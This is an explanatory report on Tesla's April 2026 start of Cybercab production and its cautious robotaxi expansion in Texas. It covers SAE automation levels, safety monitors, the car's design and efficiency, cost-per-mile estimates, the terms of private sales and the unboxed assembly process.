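# Tesla's Cybercab production start and its slower robotaxi rollout, April 2026

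## What Tesla announced in April 2026

The Cybercab is a two-seat electric car that Tesla builds only for driverless use. It has no steering wheel, pedals or side mirrors. Tesla plans to make it the main vehicle of Robotaxi, the ride-hailing service it has run in Austin, Texas, since June 2025. On April 18, 2026, Tesla began offering driverless rides in Dallas and Houston. On April 22, its chief executive, Elon Musk, told investors that the company had "just started" making the Cybercab and that he hoped to have driverless cars operating in "a dozen or so states" by the end of the year. On April 24, Musk posted on X that the Cybercab had gone into production.

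That week, Tesla's paid driverless rides in Texas were still in Model Ys, the SUV it also sells to ordinary buyers. Paid rides in the Cybercab began in Austin on September 3, according to Potter in *Tesla Will Sell Cybercabs By The End Of 2026*.

### Who has to watch the road

A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers without a human driving it. Many cars on sale can steer and brake by themselves but aren't robotaxis, because a person in the driver's seat must watch the road and is responsible for what happens. The industry classifies driving automation on a scale published by SAE International, an engineering standards body. At Level 0, the human does all the driving, perhaps with warnings or emergency braking. A Level 1 feature controls either steering or speed. A Level 2 feature controls both, but the driver must still watch the road the whole time. At Level 3, the system also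 monitors the road under limited conditions, so the human may look away but must take over on request. A Level 4 system doesn't need a human to take over. It works only within set limits, such as a mapped part of a city, and must bring the car to a safe state by itself if it can't continue. A Level 5 system can do the same without those limits.

Tesla's consumer product, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD (Supervised), is a Level 2 system. It steers, brakes and navigates while a licensed driver watches and stays responsible. Tesla states in a footnote to its *Q1 2026 Update* (2026), the April 22 letter to shareholders, that the driver must supervise actively and that the software "does not make the vehicle autonomous". Tesla counted 1.28 million active subscriptions for the quarter, including people who bought the software outright.

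Unsupervised FSD is the same family of software, run without anyone in the car responsible for watching the road. On the April 22 call, Tesla's vice president for AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, said that the robotaxis in Austin, Dallas and Houston were running what were essentially variants of version 14.3, according to *FULL TRANSCRIPT* (Alvarez, 2026). Tesla had released 14.3 to car owners that same month. An owner and a Robotaxi passenger in Dallas could therefore be riding in cars that run closely related software, though the owner must watch the road (Level 2) and the passenger need not (Level 4).

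The safety monitor falls between these two arrangements. The monitor is a Tesla employee who sits in a robotaxi to stop it or take over. A monitored ride looks much like a robotaxi ride from the back seat, and Tesla charges for it. But it is weaker evidence that the car can drive itself, because nobody outside the company can easily tell what the car would have done alone. The SAE levels don't show this either, because they classify a system by what its maker designed it to do, and a developer can put a person in a car intended for Level 4 to take over if needed. In this report, "driverless" means that nobody in the car does the monitor's job, though staff may still help remotely.

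### Robotaxi before Dallas and Houston

Tesla started its robotaxi service in Austin on June 22, 2025, using Model Ys with a safety monitor in each car. It told investors that it began removing the monitor from some Austin rides in January 2026 (Hoodline, 2026).

Axios' *Tesla launches Robotaxi service in Houston, but there's a catch* (2026) cited counts from Robotaxi Tracker, an outside watchdog group, that showed more than 40 Tesla robotaxis in Austin in the third week of April, spread over a service area of 244 square miles. Only about a dozen ran without a human monitor, three months after the first ones had started doing so. Tesla had not disclosed how many of its cars operated without a monitor, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Starts Production of Cybercab Robotaxi, Musk Says* (2026).

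The company also ran a service in the San Francisco Bay Area, where its shareholder letter listed the status as "Safety Driver". In the same letter, Tesla reported that paid Robotaxi miles had nearly doubled from the previous quarter. Paid miles include rides with a human supervising, so the figure doesn't show how much of the growth was driverless.

### Saturday, April 18: two new cities

Tesla announced the expansion through the Robotaxi account on X. It posted two videos of Model Ys driving in Dallas and Houston with nobody in the front seats, and two maps of the service areas. Business Recorder's *Tesla expands robotaxi service to Dallas, Houston* (2026) noted that Tesla gave no fleet size or prices.

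Tesla's robotaxis in Dallas and Houston had no monitors on board from the first day, whereas Austin had spent seven months with one in every car. Dallas and Houston were Tesla's first new cities to open without a supervised phase, according to Alvarez (2026) in *Tesla rolls out robotaxi service in Dallas and Houston, without safety operators*, which also reports an early fare of $6.15 for a 2.25-mile ride. Customers hailed the cars through an app. In Dallas the service ran from 6 a.m. to 2 a.m., according to FOX 4's *Tesla Robotaxi launches in Dallas*.

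The launch was tiny. In Houston the service area covered roughly 24 square miles of suburbs, nearly 14 miles northwest of downtown, and Robotaxi Tracker found two cars working there. The Dallas zone was about the same size but included all of downtown and several areas to the north, including Highland Park. Tesla did not answer Axios's questions about its Houston operations. Joann Muller, Axios's transportation correspondent, called the rollout "pretty conservative" and said Tesla would want to show progress before it reported first-quarter results four days after the launch. That is a guess about motive, though the timing fits. The launch showed that Tesla was willing to send a handful of cars into two unfamiliar cities with no one aboard to stop them, but two cars in Houston could not show much about running a taxi service there.

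### Wednesday, April 22: the earnings call

Tesla published its shareholder letter that afternoon and then took questions by webcast. Musk said in his opening remarks, "We have just started production of Cybercab".

Musk lowered expectations for output almost at once. He said that a new product with an entirely new supply chain always follows a "stretched-out S-curve", in which output stays nearly flat for a good while before it climbs, and that investors should expect initial production to be "very slow". He expected growth to turn "kind of exponential" towards the end of the year and in 2027. This was consistent with his prediction in January of an "agonizingly slow" start (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk predicts ‘agonizingly slow’ Cybercab and Optimus rollout*).

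Later in the call, in reply to a question investors had submitted about milestones for expansion beyond Austin, Musk said he hoped to have "unsupervised FSD or Robotaxi" operating in, "I don't know, a dozen or so states" by the end of 2026. He later said "probably a dozen states or more". "Unsupervised FSD or Robotaxi" could cover privately owned Teslas driving themselves as well as Tesla's own taxis, and Musk guessed on the same call that unsupervised FSD would begin to reach customers' cars in the fourth quarter. On that reading, Tesla could meet the goal without running taxis in most of those states.

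Even on the generous reading, Tesla was far from its goal. It had driverless service in one state, Texas. The shareholder letter's table of current and planned markets listed nine metropolitan areas in five states: the Bay Area, the three Texas cities, Phoenix, Miami, Orlando, Tampa and Las Vegas. The last five were marked "Preparations Underway". Claims Journal reported that Tesla had told investors that day that these five were on track for the first half of the year, but the table gives no dates. Tesla also did not name the seven or so other states it would need to reach the goal.

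Reuters' *Musk sounds cautious tone on robotaxis amid slower-than-expected rollout* (2026) compared the new goal with Musk's July 2025 forecast that robotaxis would reach half the US population by the end of that year, and quoted analysts who found the rollout slower than they had expected. The new goal can fairly be called lower, but Musk did not describe it as a reduction.

Musk said in the same answer that revenue from unsupervised FSD and Robotaxi would probably not be "super material" in 2026 but would become material "in a significant way" in 2027.

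In his prepared remarks, Musk attributed the slow expansion to testing. "The limiting factor for expansion is really rigorous validation", he said, adding that he wanted to keep what he described as a record without a single accident or injury. But near the end of the call, when an analyst from the bank Wells Fargo asked which safety measures Tesla tracked, he said much of what held back wider deployment was "not safety issues but convenience issues", because the car "gets paranoid and gets stuck". He said some robotaxis would not cross railroad tracks. Others waited at a red light that never changed, or repeatedly circled the block because construction had closed a road on their route. In Austin, a dozen or more had queued in a left-turn lane behind a bus that was stuck because a car from Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had crashed into it. If his number was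 literal, that queue was about a quarter of Tesla's Austin fleet as counted by Robotaxi Tracker.

The two explanations are consistent if validation covers more than collisions, and Elluswamy had described the work in roughly those terms a few minutes earlier. He said Tesla was dealing with robotaxis that block intersections or drop people at slightly wrong spots while also working through rare safety problems. A stuck taxi may hurt nobody, but hundreds of them would block a city's roads, so the fault still limits fleet size.

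Musk's third reason is harder to reconcile with the goal of a dozen states by December. He said that it would not make sense to deploy unsupervised FSD "at large scale" while Tesla knew of major software improvements that would make it safer. The next complete overhaul, version 15, was due "hopefully by the end of this year" and certainly, in his view, by early 2027. Tesla would therefore have to reach a dozen states before version 15 arrived or at about the same time. Musk addressed the conflict by saying that it depended on the definition of large scale. A few cars in each of a dozen states would satisfy both statements, and Houston was a recent example of what that might look like.

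### Friday, April 24: the post, and the car from February

Two days after the call, Musk posted a clip on X with the words "Cybercab has started production". Teslarati's *Tesla pulls back the curtain on Cybercab mass production* (2026) describes a Tesla video, possibly the same one, shot from inside a Cybercab. The car leaves the assembly line at Tesla's Texas factory, passes through a tunnel with the car's name on it and drives itself to a holding lot.

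Musk told investors about both the start of production and the goal of a dozen states on Wednesday's call. His later post repeated the production news but made headlines as the start of production, which can make it seem that he launched the car and then scaled back the service.

An earlier Cybercab had come off the Texas line on February 17, as Kothari reported that day in *Tesla Begins Cybercab Production. Now Comes The Hard Part*. Musk congratulated the team on "the first production Cybercab", but Quartz (2026) later called the car a prototype. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla rolls first Cybercab off production line at Giga Texas* may give the fairest description, calling it an early unit, about a month and a half ahead of the official start. Musk had named April 2026 for that start at the annual shareholder meeting in November 2025, according to Kothari (2025) in *Tesla Cybercab Production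 Will Begin In April 2026, Elon Musk Says*, and Tesla kept to that date.

Tesla formally started Cybercab production in April 2026, but it was not yet making many cars. The line had already built at least one before then. In its April 22 letter, Tesla listed the line under "Pilot Production", with a dash in place of the annual capacity it gave for the other car lines in operation, and wrote that it expected volume production during 2026. Information in the letter refers to the first quarter unless Tesla notes otherwise, which may explain why the table lagged behind Musk's words. Even so, the letter does not support Quartz's report that volume production began in April, since Tesla described it only as expected.

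### Early December 2026

By Tesla's annual meeting on December 3, the service covered eight cities in Texas and Florida, according to *特斯拉股东大会划重点* (刘, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of the meeting. Cybercabs were carrying passengers in Austin and Dallas and were due to start in Miami that month, then in Las Vegas and Arizona. Tesla said it had more than 1,000 Cybercabs in Texas and that its fleet had driven over 10 million miles autonomously, but *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026) cautioned that nobody had audited these figures. Musk also said that Tesla would sell "a few" Cybercabs to private buyers in December, but *Tesla Will Sell 'A Few' Cybercabs This Month, Elon Musk Says* (Levin) reported that the company had not finished the software an owner would need to rescue a stuck one. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) was still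 investigating how Tesla had determined that the car was legal for the road.

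## The Cybercab's design and the cost of a driverless mile

Musk unveiled the Cybercab on October 10, 2024, at an event called "We, Robot" at Warner Bros. Studios in Burbank, California. Twenty concept cars drove themselves around the studio lot and gave rides to guests. Musk said the car would cost less than $30,000 and that Tesla intended to produce it before 2027. He gave almost no engineering details. As InsideEVs complained at the time, nobody outside Tesla knew the battery size, the charging speed or even which wheels the motor would drive.

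The production Cybercab looks much like the car guests saw that night, with two seats, two doors that swing outward and upward, a rear hatch and no rear window. According to Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* (2026), the nearest door opens by itself as the person who ordered the ride walks up, and a button below the window opens it if that fails. Once the car is moving, passengers control very little. They can change the destination in the app, adjust the temperature on the touchscreen, or press a Stop button in the ceiling, which makes the car pull over, ends the ride and connects them to a Tesla support employee.

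The bigger changes were not visible. A week after the event, *Tesla's Cybercab Wireless Charging Video May Tell Us A Lot* (Williams, 2024) reported a rumored range of 200 miles at 5.5 miles per kilowatt-hour (kWh), which implies a battery of about 36 kWh. The production car has a 48 kWh battery and a range of about 293 miles. It also has a charging port, which Musk had said it would not need. In August 2026, Tesla showed a Cybercab with a roof antenna for Starlink satellite internet, though the car doesn't need the connection to drive.

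### The version with a steering wheel

In 2022, two years before the unveiling, Musk argued inside Tesla that the company should build only a robotaxi as its next vehicle. The chief designer, Franz von Holzhausen, and Lars Moravy, now vice president of vehicle engineering, wanted to use the new platform (the engineering that several models share) for a small, inexpensive car with a steering wheel as well, which Tesla could build on the same assembly line. Musk reluctantly agreed by September, according to Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of him. The next month, Tesla said publicly that it expected cars on the new platform to cost half as much as a Model 3 or Model Y.

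The compromise lasted about a year and a half. In April 2024, Reuters reported that Tesla had cancelled the inexpensive car and would use its chassis for the robotaxi. Musk promptly announced an August unveiling, which he later moved to October because of a design change.

A small car with a steering wheel could have earned money even if Tesla's software never worked without a driver, and it would have helped pay for the factory equipment the two models shared. The Cybercab gives Tesla no such fallback, because it can't carry passengers without working unsupervised software. In exchange, Tesla could leave out every part that exists only for a human driver and shape the body around two passengers. Tesla chose to omit the steering wheel even though the body can accommodate one. Hogan's *Full Tesla Cybercab Specs* notes that Tesla fitted steering wheels and pedals to some test cars.

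### What each choice saves

Tesla justifies the two seats by saying that more than 90% of vehicle miles are driven with one or two people aboard. A smaller cabin needs less material and pushes aside less air. The body narrows towards the back like a teardrop. Tesla says its drag coefficient, a measure of how much air resistance a shape creates, is under 0.20, which few production cars achieve.

The 90% figure describes driving in general, though, so it doesn't show how many taxi customers will travel in a group of three or with a small child. Tesla does not currently allow children under 13 in the Cybercab. Groups of three or more have to take a Model Y, so Tesla must keep a second type of car in the fleet. Luggage is less of a problem. The trunk holds 20.2 cubic feet, enough for two checked bags and two carry-ons, and Tesla limits the load to 220 pounds.

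The Cybercab has no steering column, pedals or side mirrors, so Tesla avoids the work of fitting them. It also has no glove box or front trunk, and its hood doesn't open. One of Tesla's lead engineers said in late 2024 that the car had roughly half as many parts as a Model 3.

The Cybercab is also the first Tesla with only front-wheel drive. Electrek's *Tesla Cybercab full specs revealed* (2026) attributes this to packaging and cost, because a front motor removes the need for a rear subframe and a driveshaft. The driveshaft argument is weak, since an electric car with a rear motor has no long driveshaft to remove. Braking may be a better reason. A car's weight shifts onto its front wheels as it slows, so a front motor can recover more energy as electricity before the tires slip, which is useful in a city taxi that brakes often.

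Tesla also does not paint the outer panels. They get their gold color in the mold, through reaction injection molding, in which liquid ingredients react and harden into plastic. Tesla says skipping the spraying and drying saves time and money, but has not said how much. The new assembly process, which Tesla calls "unboxed", is supposed to save more.

The resulting car weighs 3,113 pounds, at least 700 less than the lightest Model 3. Hogan calls it the lightest electric car on the US market, while Electrek found it surprisingly heavy for a two-seater and compared it with the Mazda Miata, a gasoline sports car that weighs about 2,341 pounds. Both are right, because the battery alone weighs roughly 680 pounds by Electrek's estimate, most of the difference from the Miata.

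The car can carry 617 pounds. With a full trunk, that leaves a little under 200 pounds for each passenger, so two large adults with heavy luggage could exceed the limit.

### Battery, range and the efficiency record

The battery and range figures come from Tesla's filings with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which oversees range and energy ratings for cars sold in the United States. Tesla listed a 326-volt battery with a capacity of 146 ampere-hours, which works out to 47.6 kWh.

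In the laboratory test, the car covered 418 miles on a charge. The EPA requires makers to adjust such results for heating, air conditioning and harder driving, usually by multiplying them by 0.7. Hogan made this adjustment and got 292.7 miles. The widely quoted 293 miles is therefore a journalist's calculation, although it fits a Tesla executive's earlier claim of "close to 300 miles".

Moravy confirmed that the Cybercab is certified to use 165 watt-hours per mile, according to Electrek's *Tesla Cybercab* (2026). That made it the most efficient electric car ever produced. It uses 28% less energy per mile than the runner-up on Electrek's list, the Lucid Air Pure, which uses 230 watt-hours.

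The comparison may somewhat overstate the Cybercab's advantage. EPA ratings for electric cars normally count all the electricity drawn from the wall, including charging losses. Tesla's filing lists 53.4 kWh from the wall for a full charge, or about 182 watt-hours per mile over 293 miles. The 165 figure is much closer to the battery's capacity divided by the range (163), so it probably leaves out charging losses. Even at 182, the Cybercab would use about a fifth less energy per mile than the Lucid.

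Electrek also objected that comparing a two-seater with family cars is like comparing a motorcycle's fuel economy with a sedan's. That objection matters less for a taxi than for someone choosing a family car, because a Model Y carrying one passenger uses energy to move several empty seats.

Tesla says the car is designed to last 500,000 miles. At 293 miles a charge, that would take the equivalent of about 1,700 full charges. A taxi driving 200 miles every day would need nearly seven years to cover that distance. No Cybercab has carried paying passengers for more than a few months, so nobody has been able to check this engineering target.

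### From no plug to a hidden port

At the unveiling, Musk said the Cybercab would have no plug and would charge by induction. The car parks over a pad, a coil in the pad creates a changing magnetic field, and a second coil under the car turns the field back into electric current. This suits a driverless fleet because nobody has to connect a cable. Tesla said it expected the system to be more than 90% efficient.

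*Tesla Gave A Glimpse Of The Cybercab's Wireless Charging Speed* (Nedelea, 2024) describes an animation shown at the event, in which a Cybercab at 35% charge draws 19 kilowatts from a pad. At that rate, the production battery would take more than an hour and a half to fill. IBTimes UK's *Tesla Cybercab Charging Sightings Suggest a Shift* noted that 19 kilowatts is faster than Tesla's 11.5-kilowatt home charger but slower than its public Superchargers.

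Tesla then put a charging port on the car after all. Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab spotted with interesting charging solution, stimulating discussion* describes an employee connecting a test car to a Supercharger through a rear port behind a manually opened door. The production car has a concealed port that takes only direct current, which fast chargers supply. Unlike most electric cars, it has no equipment to convert a home's alternating current, so it can't charge overnight from a garage outlet.

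Leaving out the converter is a small loss for a taxi fleet with its own fast chargers, and it presumably saves some money and weight. It is much more awkward for a private buyer.

Tesla still plans to charge the fleet wirelessly, and one proposed robotaxi depot would have up to 80 wireless chargers. Until such depots open, workers have to plug the cars in, and their wages are part of the cost of each mile. A car driving 200 miles a day would need about two full charges every three days.

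### Working out the cost of a mile

Tesla has not published what a Cybercab costs to build or run, but the retail price and efficiency rating are enough for a rough estimate of two parts of the cost, the car and its electricity. The estimate assumes that the car lasts as long as Tesla says it is designed to, that electricity costs 15 cents per kWh, and that the car drives 40% of its miles empty, on the way to a pickup, a charger or a parking place.

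| Item | Calculation | Cents per mile |
|---|---|---|
| Car | $29,990 ÷ 500,000 miles | 6.0 |
| Electricity | 0.165 kWh × 15 cents | 2.5 |
| Total per mile driven | 6.0 + 2.5 | 8.5 |
| Total per paid mile | 8.5 ÷ 0.6 | 14.1 |

The last step matters because passengers pay only for the miles they ride. If a taxi drives 100 miles but carries passengers for only 60 of them, the fares from those 60 miles must cover the cost of all 100.

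The cost per paid mile depends heavily on how long the car lasts. If the average Cybercab lasts only 250,000 miles because of worn-out batteries, crashes or vandalism, the car costs 12 cents a mile instead of 6, and the total rises from 14 cents to about 24 cents per paid mile. Cutting empty miles from 40% to 20% would have a smaller effect, lowering the original 14 cents to about 11. Doubling the price of electricity would add about 4 cents to each paid mile.

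Electrek calculated that, at 16 cents per kWh, the Cybercab's electricity costs 2.6 cents a mile, against 3.8 cents for a Model 3. That saves only 1.2 cents a mile, though over 500,000 miles it adds up to $6,000, a fifth of the car's price. The Miami Herald's *Tesla Cybercab Could Cost Just 2.6¢ Per Mile To Run* could lead readers to think the figure includes other running costs, but it covers only electricity. Efficiency probably helps Tesla at least as much by letting it fit a smaller battery. A car that used a third more energy per mile would need a battery of about 63 kWh to match the Cybercab's range.

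The retail price is also only a proxy for what Tesla spends on each car. The company may be selling below cost, especially while output is low and the factory's expenses are spread over few cars. It can afford to because private buyers also pay a monthly fee. Or it may already profit on each sale, in which case its own taxis cost it less than $29,990.

The 14 cents leave out many costs. Somebody must clean and repair the cars and replace their tires. Tesla employs remote staff to answer passengers and help cars that get stuck. It also has to insure the fleet or pay for crashes itself, rent or build depots, and finance cars that take years to pay for themselves.

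Tesla told investors in July 2025 that it was aiming for an operating cost of less than 30 cents a mile. If the target covers every mile driven, 21.5 cents a mile remain after the car and its electricity, or $43 a day for a taxi that drives 200 miles. If it covers only paid miles, 9.5 cents per mile driven remain, or $19 a day. Private buyers pay Tesla about $10 a day for software, connectivity, maintenance and roadside help, and their cars will probably drive far less than a taxi. A budget of $19 a day looks very tight for cleaning, repairing, insuring, parking and remotely supporting a busy taxi, while $43 seems possible, at least if one remote employee can look after many cars.

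### Estimates for Tesla and Waymo

Outside estimates are much higher than Tesla's target. In December 2025, The Information reported that Morgan Stanley analysts estimated that Tesla's robotaxis cost 81 cents a mile to operate and Waymo's about $1.43. The analysts expected new vehicles to lower Waymo's cost to between 99 cents and $1.08 a mile in 2026.

These figures predate the Cybercab's first paying passenger and were published before Tesla began removing the safety monitors in Austin, so they can't show what a Cybercab costs to run now. They suggest how far Tesla had to go, since 81 cents is nearly three times the target.

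Every $10,000 off the price of a car saves only 2 cents a mile if the car lasts 500,000 miles, or 4 cents if it lasts 250,000. To get from 81 cents a mile to 30, Tesla would therefore have to find most of the savings in labor, insurance and cleaning, and in keeping its cars busy.

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that studies energy and transport, reported in 2026 that Waymo's Jaguar robotaxis initially cost more than $100,000 each and that its newer vehicles cost around $70,000. The agency linked Tesla's much lower cost target to the fact that Tesla relies on cameras alone, while Waymo also uses lidar (laser sensors) and radar.

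Over 500,000 miles, a $100,000 car costs 20 cents a mile, a $70,000 car 14 cents, and the Cybercab 6 cents. Tesla's advantage on the car itself would then be 8 to 14 cents a mile, less than a quarter of the 62-cent gap that Morgan Stanley estimated between the two companies. If all the cars lasted half as long, the advantage would double but still account for less than half of the gap. The analysts must have assumed much shorter working lives or large differences in other costs.

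Their forecast for Waymo supports the same conclusion. They expected its new vehicles to save 35 to 44 cents a mile, whereas a drop in price from $100,000 to $70,000 saves only 6 cents a mile over 500,000 miles. Without the analysts' assumptions, the gap between 81 cents and $1.43 is not good evidence that Tesla's car gives it a lasting lead. By their own forecast, Tesla's advantage could shrink to 18 to 27 cents a mile within a year, measured against Waymo's newer vehicles.

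### Selling the car to private buyers

In 2024, Musk described the Cybercab as both a company taxi and a $30,000 car that people could buy and send out on Tesla's network to earn money while they slept or worked. Tesla took the first step towards selling it to individuals on November 13, 2026. "Select customers are now being invited to purchase Cybercab for personal use," the company wrote on X, as quoted in Levin's *Tesla Opens Cybercab Orders To 'Select Customers' At $29,990*. The car was priced at $29,990 before taxes, Tesla's lowest price ever for a vehicle, plus a mandatory subscription of $299 a month.

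Buyers pay a nonrefundable $1,000 deposit. Potter reports in *Tesla Cybercab Orders Open At $29,990. Subscription Is Mandatory* that the car comes with the first month's subscription and that Tesla planned to begin deliveries in Austin in December. The car works only inside the Robotaxi service areas, whose boundaries Tesla can change. At the time, they covered parts of eight cities: Austin, Dallas, Fort Worth, Houston and San Antonio in Texas, and Miami, Orlando and Tampa in Florida.

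The subscription covers the driving software, connectivity, roadside assistance and routine maintenance, including tires and windshields. An owner who stops paying can't use the car, whereas owners of Tesla's other models can cancel FSD (Supervised), which costs $99 a month, and still drive. TechSpot's *Tesla is selling the Cybercab to private buyers* (2026) reported that Tesla can raise the Cybercab fee with only 30 days' notice. Musk called $299 "too high" and suggested $115, or something closer to $99.

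Whether this fulfills the promise of a car under $30,000 depends on how one counts. The YouTuber Marques Brownlee had offered to shave his head if Tesla delivered a Cybercab for less than that before 2027. Musk mocked him after the announcement, and Brownlee replied that he didn't expect to have to shave his head.

TechSpot put the cost of the car and five years of subscription at about $47,600, more than the price of a new Model 3 or Model Y. For an owner who rides 12,000 miles a year, that comes to about 79 cents a mile before electricity, insurance and taxes. The same car in a taxi fleet might cost 6 cents a mile. The subscription accounts for part of the difference, but most of it comes from mileage, because a private car is parked most of the time.

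Owners could normally recover some of that money by selling the car later. But the first sales agreements, which Muller obtained for *Tesla's Cybercab* (2026), bar them from selling or transferring it without Tesla's permission. Owners who do so without permission owe at least $50,000, and Tesla can disable the car remotely. Owners generally can't lend the car unless they ride along, although Tesla can authorize exceptions in its app. They must also buy their own insurance, even though Tesla's software drives the car. Muller found it unclear which insurers would offer a policy, or how Tesla and the owner would share liability after a crash.

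The agreements also forbid owners from using the car for ride-hailing or deliveries without Tesla's authorization, which for now rules out the income Musk promised in 2024. According to TechSpot, Elluswamy, Tesla's AI software chief, has suggested that customers' cars could join the network in the second quarter of 2027. That date may not be specific to the network, because Dow (2026), in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*, reports that Tesla gave the same quarter on its October 21 earnings call for bringing unsupervised FSD to customers' cars. Unsupervised driving alone would not make those cars ready to carry strangers, since somebody would still have to clean them, charge them and take responsibility when something goes wrong.

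Tesla doesn't seem to expect much from private sales. Moravy said on the October call that every Cybercab then coming off the line went into the company's own fleet. Musk added that Tesla would own and operate the great majority of Cybercabs, Hogan reported in *'End Of The Year': Tesla Says Cybercab Customer Deliveries Will Begin Soon*. Yet in September Tesla had asked for expressions of interest from people who might buy and run whole fleets of them, which Dow found hard to reconcile with Musk's answer. Fleet owners could keep the cars busy enough to lower the cost per mile, and they would take over cleaning, depots and financing. In return, Tesla would give up part of the fares, but it has not said how it would divide them.

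## How the Cybercab is built and how fast output has grown

Tesla builds the Cybercab at Gigafactory Texas, its plant near Austin, using a new method it calls the unboxed process. When Tesla presented the process to investors in March 2023, it said the method could shrink a factory's floor space by more than 40% and cut production costs by as much as half. Tesla later cancelled the inexpensive car with a steering wheel but kept the process for the Cybercab, and it repeated that plan in its July 2025 letter to shareholders, Teslarati reported.

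### The unboxed process

In an ordinary car factory, presses stamp sheet metal into panels and robots weld the panels into a complete body shell. The shell goes through the paint shop, usually with its doors on so that the color matches. Workers then take the doors off to make room, and fit the wiring, carpets, dashboard and seats through the openings. Only a few people can reach inside at once. The cars move in single file, so a fault at one station can hold up every car behind it.

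With the unboxed process, Tesla keeps the car in pieces for much longer. Separate teams build the front, rear, sides and floor at the same time, and each finishes its section while it is still open and easy to reach. For example, workers can bolt seats onto the floor without lifting them through a doorway. Tesla paints only the parts that need it, so the Cybercab's molded outer panels are not painted. Tesla then joins all the finished sections in a single step at the end.

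The drawback is that all the sections have to fit together at that last step. On an ordinary line, workers can correct a crooked shell before installing the upholstery. Tesla's workers can't easily grind, weld or repaint a section that already contains seats and wiring, so they have to make each one very accurately. And if one section is late, the others have to wait.

Tesla says the process makes the production line half as long, and in September 2026 Musk said it made production more than five times faster than traditional car manufacturing. But a shorter line doesn't by itself produce more cars. For example, a car might need ten hours of work, all in sequence, with one car leaving the line every minute. If four teams each did two hours of that work at the same time, and a fifth team spent two hours joining the sections, each car would take four hours to build. Far fewer cars would be on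 the line at once, so the line could be shorter, but one car would still leave every minute. The rate rises only if each station finishes its step faster, which may be possible because more people and robots can reach an open section.

Musk said at Tesla's annual meeting in November 2025 that the Cybercab line should eventually finish a car about every ten seconds, compared with roughly a minute for the Model Y.

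Tesla has shown that it can build cars this way and put them into paid service, but the shorter line and the savings are still only its claims. Its own figures don't yet support its claim about speed. In October 2026, Tesla put the Texas plant's installed capacity at more than 125,000 Cybercabs and more than 375,000 Model Ys a year, according to 苏 (2026), in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*, a Chinese report on its third-quarter results. The Cybercab capacity is about a third of that for the conventionally built Model Y, and would mean one car every four minutes if the plant ran around the clock. Tesla may have installed only the first part of what it plans, so these figures don't rule out a much faster line later.

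### Why output starts slowly

In April, Musk described the production ramp as an S-curve, in which output grows slowly at first, then quickly, and levels off as the factory nears capacity. He had explained the slow start in January, saying that production takes longer to speed up when more of the parts and steps are new, and that nearly everything in the Cybercab is new.

A factory can finish cars only as fast as its scarcest part arrives. If it gets enough cameras for 500 cars a day but enough door motors for only 20, it can finish 20 cars a day. Once it gets more door motors, the next scarcest part limits output.

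Having many new parts makes this worse. If a car has 100 of them, and each independently has a 99% chance of being available and in good order on a given day, all 100 are ready on only about 37% of days. At 99.9%, all 100 are ready on about 90% of days. Real factories keep spare stock, so they don't stop every time something is late. But the example shows how months of small repairs can produce little visible progress and then a sudden jump.

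Moravy described the same limit on the October call. According to 苏, he said Tesla's existing factories had run at record speed in the third quarter but that the slowest process or the supply of parts still limited their output. He was speaking about all Tesla's factories, most of which have built the same models for years.

An S-curve explains a slow start, but investors can't use it to predict when output will rise steeply. Output at a factory in serious trouble would also be nearly flat for the first few months.

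### Battery packs and 4680 cells

In its April 2026 letter, Tesla wrote that battery pack capacity "continues to be the limiting factor" on increasing vehicle production. It repeated this in July in its *Q2 2026 Update* (2026), specifying that it meant production worldwide. Tesla was adding pack capacity at its Berlin factory, among other measures.

A pack is the finished battery that goes into a car, made up of many cells with wiring, cooling and a housing. Each Cybercab needs 528 cells of the 4680 type, which are cylinders 46 millimeters wide and 80 millimeters long. Tesla makes these cells in Texas, where it listed an installed capacity of more than 40 gigawatt-hours a year in July. It said it was increasing production to supply the Cybercab, the Tesla Semi truck and more Model Ys.

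Installed cell capacity of 40 gigawatt-hours a year would be enough for roughly 840,000 Cybercabs, at about 48 kilowatt-hours each. Building 125,000 a year would take 15% of that capacity. Two million would take about 95 gigawatt-hours, more than twice the total. Tesla warns that installed capacity is not the same as current production, and other models also need some of the cells.

Cells are therefore unlikely to have limited Cybercab production in 2026, unless the Texas cell plant was running far below capacity. Assembling cells into packs could still be the problem, especially since the Cybercab's pack is new, but neither letter mentions a shortage of Cybercab packs. Tesla was building more than 450,000 vehicles a quarter, and a shortage that matters at that scale need not affect a car it builds in the hundreds. Tesla could also give the Cybercab priority.

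Tesla may not have wanted to increase output faster. According to EVANNEX's *Tesla's Q2 Was Strong But Building the Future is Expensive*, an accessory seller's summary of the July earnings call, Tesla was matching Cybercab production to the pace at which it could safely expand driverless driving. Musk said that because the chassis was entirely new, Tesla had to build up miles in it with retrofitted cars before deploying it widely. PBS also reported that he wanted more time to test the chassis.

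If Tesla held production back because it had nowhere to use the cars, low output in the summer is only weak evidence that the unboxed process was failing, though it is no evidence that the process was succeeding.

### The change of wording in July

Tesla told investors in April that the Cybercab, the Semi and the Megapack 3, a large battery for power grids, were "on schedule for volume production starting in 2026". In the same part of its July letter, Tesla left out the Cybercab and the word "volume", writing only that the Semi and Megapack 3 "remain on schedule for production starting in 2026".

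Part of this change can be explained by the fact that Cybercab production had already started, as Tesla announced elsewhere in the July letter, so the car no longer belonged in a list of products waiting to start. In the table of factories, Tesla also moved the Cybercab from "Pilot Production" to "Production", with a capacity of more than 125,000 a year. The change therefore doesn't necessarily mean that Tesla has quietly abandoned volume production of the Cybercab for the year.

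That explanation doesn't account for the missing word "volume", which Tesla also removed from its plans for the Semi and Megapack 3 and from the sentence about Optimus, its humanoid robot. Tesla seems to have decided to promise less across the whole range. It didn't announce a delay to the Cybercab, but it no longer told investors in that outlook to expect volume production in 2026.

The new capacity figure describes what the equipment should be able to produce. Tesla noted beneath the table that installed capacity does not equal the current production rate and that new limits may emerge as production rises.

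### From the first car to 1,224 registrations

Tesla doesn't publish how many Cybercabs it makes. By mid-March 2026, a month after the first one came off the line, people had seen test cars on public roads in Austin and Silicon Valley. By July, observers had spotted more than 200 at the Texas plant, and Tesla had begun giving employees rides around the site.

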